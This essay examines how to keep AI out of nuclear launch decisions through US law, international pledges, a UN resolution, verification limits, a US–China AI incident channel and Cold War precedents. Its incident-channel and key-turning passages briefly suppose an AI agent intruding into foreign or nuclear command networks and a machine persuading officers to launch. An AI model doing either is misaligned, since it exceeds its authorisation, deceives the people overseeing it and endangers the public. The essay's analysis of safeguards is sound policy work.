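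A new administration can replace a posture review, but changing a law takes Congress. The US defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including how the weapons function, how forces confirm that an order is genuine, and the principle that carrying out a president's order requires positive human action. The provision states a policy but sets no penalty for breaching it. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

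SIPRI's June 2025 figure of "just over half" of nuclear-armed states means five of the nine. They were probably the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and Pakistan, which backed similar wording at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. Later counts of seven appear to add India and Russia, which would leave Israel and North Korea as the exceptions. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that an Indian delegate told the United Nations in October 2026 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Russia has supported human control of military AI in more general terms. The two figures are compatible if the later one includes newer statements and accepts vaguer ones.

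### What the pledges leave out

Christopher Ford, a former senior arms-control official at the US State Department, calls the Biden-Xi statement "low-hanging fruit" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026), because he thinks leaders were always unlikely to let a machine decide to use nuclear weapons. He is more worried about conventional war, in which an AI system trained to win battles might recommend striking a command post that also controls nuclear weapons. Pledges on nuclear use do not limit the pace of conventional targeting, and Ford cites a report that an operator using the Pentagon's Maven software can approve 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it.

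India's position shows how much a state can do without breaking such a pledge. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could attack nuclear-related infrastructure, and claims that India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He names neither the target nor the weapon, so AI's contribution is hard to judge. Even if he is right, India would not have broken its principle on nuclear use, because it used no nuclear weapon.

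The pledges also leave their main terms undefined. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found broad agreement that humans should keep control, but no clear definition of which actions this covers. In China, the term NC3 refers mainly to software and applications for technical command systems. The American definition includes infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decisions and directing forces. If both countries promised to keep AI out of NC3, their promises would therefore cover different systems.

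### Why inspectors cannot count software

Missiles are large, take years to build, and stay where inspectors can find them. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Suppose a state promises to put one warhead on each of its 100 missiles but secretly puts three on each of ten. Inspectors who open 18 missiles chosen at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, which makes cheating risky.

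Suppose the same state promises that no model will order a launch. Inspectors could visit all 100 command posts and find a human at every desk. A software update the next morning could remove the need for human approval at every post, with no change visible from outside. The state could also keep a second version of the software on an ordinary computer elsewhere.

Showing inspectors the code would not settle the matter either, since nobody can fully predict a neural network's behaviour from its weights. A rival might also learn from the code how to attack the command system. Engineers could instead give inspectors a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the software that changes if anyone alters the program. A matching fingerprint would confirm that a computer was running the same version as last year without revealing the code, but it could not rule out the use of another computer.

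Physical safeguards are easier to inspect. If a missile can receive its launch signal only after two people turn keys that close an electrical circuit, inspectors could examine the circuit. They could confirm that a machine cannot launch the missile alone, but they could not tell whether a machine had convinced the two people to turn their keys.

### The United Nations and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

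In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It calls for human control and oversight of any NC3 that uses AI, and for nuclear-armed states to include this commitment in their national policies. The resolution is broader than the Biden-Xi statement because it covers the command system as well as the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nearly 120 states voted in favour, fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia, and more than 40 abstained.

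The resolution is not legally binding and has no inspectors. Other governments can use it to ask each nuclear-armed state to publish its policy, and then compare the answers. Voting against it did not necessarily mean opposing human control, since the United States had already made its own pledge.

The NPT's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), as the previous two had in 2015 and 2022. A consensus text would have been accepted by the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, but it would have left out India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

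The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control negotiations. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. New START had expired in February, as Kang notes in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, so the United States and Russia no longer have a treaty limiting their arsenals, let alone one that could be extended to software.

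### The US–China incident channel

The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is mainly meant for unauthorised actions, such as an AI agent breaking into the other country's networks. It would let the government responsible explain before the victim assumed the worst. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The American one refers to "SI incidents", using President Donald Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", and the Chinese one refers to "AI incidents", but neither defines an incident.

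Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different triggers for using the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, proposed using it when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

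A low threshold could easily overwhelm the people running the channel. In the earlier example of 10,000 stray intrusions a year, Triolo's trigger would produce about 27 alerts a day, and officials might start to ignore them. Chan's would produce far fewer but could miss an agent that had entered a nuclear command network and not yet damaged anything. The governments could use both, sending routine reports to technical staff and anything involving military command straight to senior officials.

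Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents. Even then, the nine days OpenAI needed in the Hugging Face case would have delayed any alert. Neither government could check whether the other reported everything, but each could compare the reports it received with the intrusions it had found itself, and could lose confidence in the other if it kept leaving some out.

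US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether the formal dialogue due that month took place.

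After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such a pledge would extend human control to conventional war, which the earlier pledges leave out. But Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports only Xi's more general call to keep AI under human control, and the United States had published no account of the talks as of 20 November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. Until both governments publish the same wording, the evidence for the broader pledge is Bessent's description.

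The word "major" also leaves a gap. In the earlier example of two patrol drones, the first step was jamming a radio, which no government would call a major operation. By the time the drones had attacked a ship, the moment for the human decision that the pledge requires would already have passed.

### Hotlines and notices

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to settle. It carried text, which gave leaders a written record and translators time to work. Operators sent test messages every hour, so each side knew the other was listening.

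A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent for AI. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion. They also promised to give notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, when this might create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could adapt the second promise to cover an AI agent found in a warning network. The country that found the agent would then have to notify the other, which would help if the agent's owner did not yet know what it had done.

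China and the United States have often lost contact when relations were bad. In August 2022 China suspended meetings under a 1998 agreement on maritime safety after Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents might fail in the same way, because a government can treat taking a call as a favour to its rival.

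Regular use could make that less likely. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this point in its title. There are some signs of such a habit. American and Chinese officers discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and maritime safety in Shanghai later that month, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (Global Times, 2026).

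### Rules of behaviour at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and two incidents late in the decade could have looked like attacks. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the US and Soviet navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. They used agreed signals to announce what a ship was about to do. Officers from both sides met every year to review incidents, usually out of public view, and kept meeting through most of the tense early 1980s.

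The agreement did not limit the number or type of ships, so nobody had to inspect shipyards. Each captain could see whether the other was following the rules. The same approach might work for autonomous weapons, since a navy can observe a drone's behaviour without seeing its code. In the strait example, a ban on jamming another vessel would have removed the first hostile step. An agreed signal for "avoiding an obstacle" could have explained the swerve that started the exchange, provided both navies had programmed their drones to recognise it.

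The 1972 text would need changes before it could do this. It defines aircraft as manned and ships as having a crew, so it does not clearly cover drones. A drone's good peacetime record would also be weaker evidence of how it would behave after an update or in a war.

### The Year 2000 centre

The United States and Russia built a joint safeguard against a software fault in their nuclear warning systems. Many older computers stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Officials feared that warning computers might fail or show false attacks at midnight on 31 December 1999. A screen that went blank could be almost as frightening as a false alarm, because a government might suspect that an enemy had blinded its sensors before attacking.

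The project nearly failed when Russia suspended cooperation in the spring of 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The two governments did not sign the agreement until September. The Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability opened on 30 December at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado and closed on 15 January 2000. Russian and American officers watched data from US warning sensors together, with telephone lines to their own commands. If a screen in Russia had falsely shown an American attack, the Russian officers in Colorado could have told Moscow that the American sensors showed no launch.

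On New Year's Eve the sensors detected several short-range missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya. The missiles posed no danger to the United States. The date change caused no false warning of attack, but it disabled a ground station for American spy satellites for several hours.

No serious false alarm occurred, so there is no evidence of how well the centre would have handled one. The idea was sound because American sensors were unlikely to share a fault with Russian software. But the Russian officers could see only what the United States chose to show them, so the centre would have helped more if Moscow already thought an attack unlikely than if it suspected an American trick.

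AI is a harder problem for such a centre because nobody knows when the next failure will happen, so the centre would need to be permanent. In June 2000 Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

### Limits a state can adopt alone

A state can reduce the danger from entanglement by separating its nuclear forces from its conventional ones. It might use different missiles, bases and command links for each. A rival's targeting program would then be less likely to destroy a nuclear weapon or warning link by mistake. The rival could see separate bases from space but could not easily tell which cables carried nuclear orders.

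Separation requires extra satellites and bases. It also lets a rival identify which launchers are nuclear, which makes them easier to target on purpose. Some governments may want the ambiguity, because an enemy that fears hitting a nuclear missile may leave the conventional ones alone. Separation is therefore safest for a state whose nuclear forces can survive even when a rival can identify them.

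A state can also give its leaders more time to decide whether an alarm is real. Officials resolved the 1979 false alarm in under six minutes, the Russians took about ten minutes in 1995, and Petrov recalled that the 1983 alarm took 23. Eight minutes would have been enough to resolve only the first of these, but half an hour would have been enough for all three. To gain that time, a state could stop planning to launch on warning, or store warheads apart from missiles. The Arms Control Association wants the major nuclear powers to move away from prompt retaliation, and India has sponsored a UN resolution against keeping nuclear weapons on high alert since 1998.

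The main objection is that a government with stored warheads might hurry to fit them during a crisis, and its rival might strike before it finished. This is a serious problem for a small force on a few known bases, but much less so for a state with submarines at sea, which can wait because its rival cannot destroy them.

The third option is to keep AI out of specific functions. A government could bar learned models from confirming that a launch order is genuine, or bar any single model from reading both satellite and radar data. Such rules are more useful than a general promise of human control because engineers and auditors inside the country can check them. A rival could not verify them, but they protect the state that adopts them from its own mistakes even if the rival doubts them.

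### The case against limits

Limits can also rule out useful systems. An American president warned of an attack has minutes to choose from a short list of planned strikes. Ford argues that AI might let the president remove a target from a strike or compare civilian deaths under different options. He thinks such a system should be compared with what presidents can do now, not with what they could do given many advisers and several days to think. He also suggests that once an all-out nuclear war had begun, there might be some logic in letting machines hunt the enemy's remaining weapons, although this would contradict the Biden-Xi statement.

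The first argument is a good reason to draw limits narrowly. A government could allow software to calculate the effects of a strike but forbid it to recommend one. The second argument concerns a war that deterrence has failed to prevent, but building the system would affect the years before that war, when a rival might take the system for preparation for a first strike and a fault might set it off.

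Critics also object that a state that keeps its promise may fall behind a rival that secretly breaks the same promise. How much this matters depends on what the state is giving up. An automatic launcher that might fire by mistake endangers its owner whatever the rival does. A government that judges the launcher's risks to exceed its benefits should reject it even if the rival builds one, so the promise needs no verification.

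Programs that track nuclear launchers pose a different problem. Suppose two governments each rate the possible outcomes as follows: 4 for having the only tracker, 3 for neither having one, 2 for both having one, and 1 for being the only one without. Each does better with a tracker, whether the other lacks one (4 rather than 3) or has one (2 rather than 1). Both therefore buy one and end up at 2, although both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise that nobody can check will not solve it.

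But these ratings assume that frightening a rival does a tracker's owner no harm. Suppose each government realises that being the only one with a tracker might push the other into launch on warning, and so lowers its rating for having the only tracker from 4 to 2.5. If the rival has no tracker, restraint is now the better choice, since 3 is more than 2.5. If the rival has one, buying is still better. Both governments could then keep a limit if each was confident enough that the other was keeping it too. With these numbers, each would need to put the chance that its rival has no tracker above two in three, which is a much lower standard than proof.
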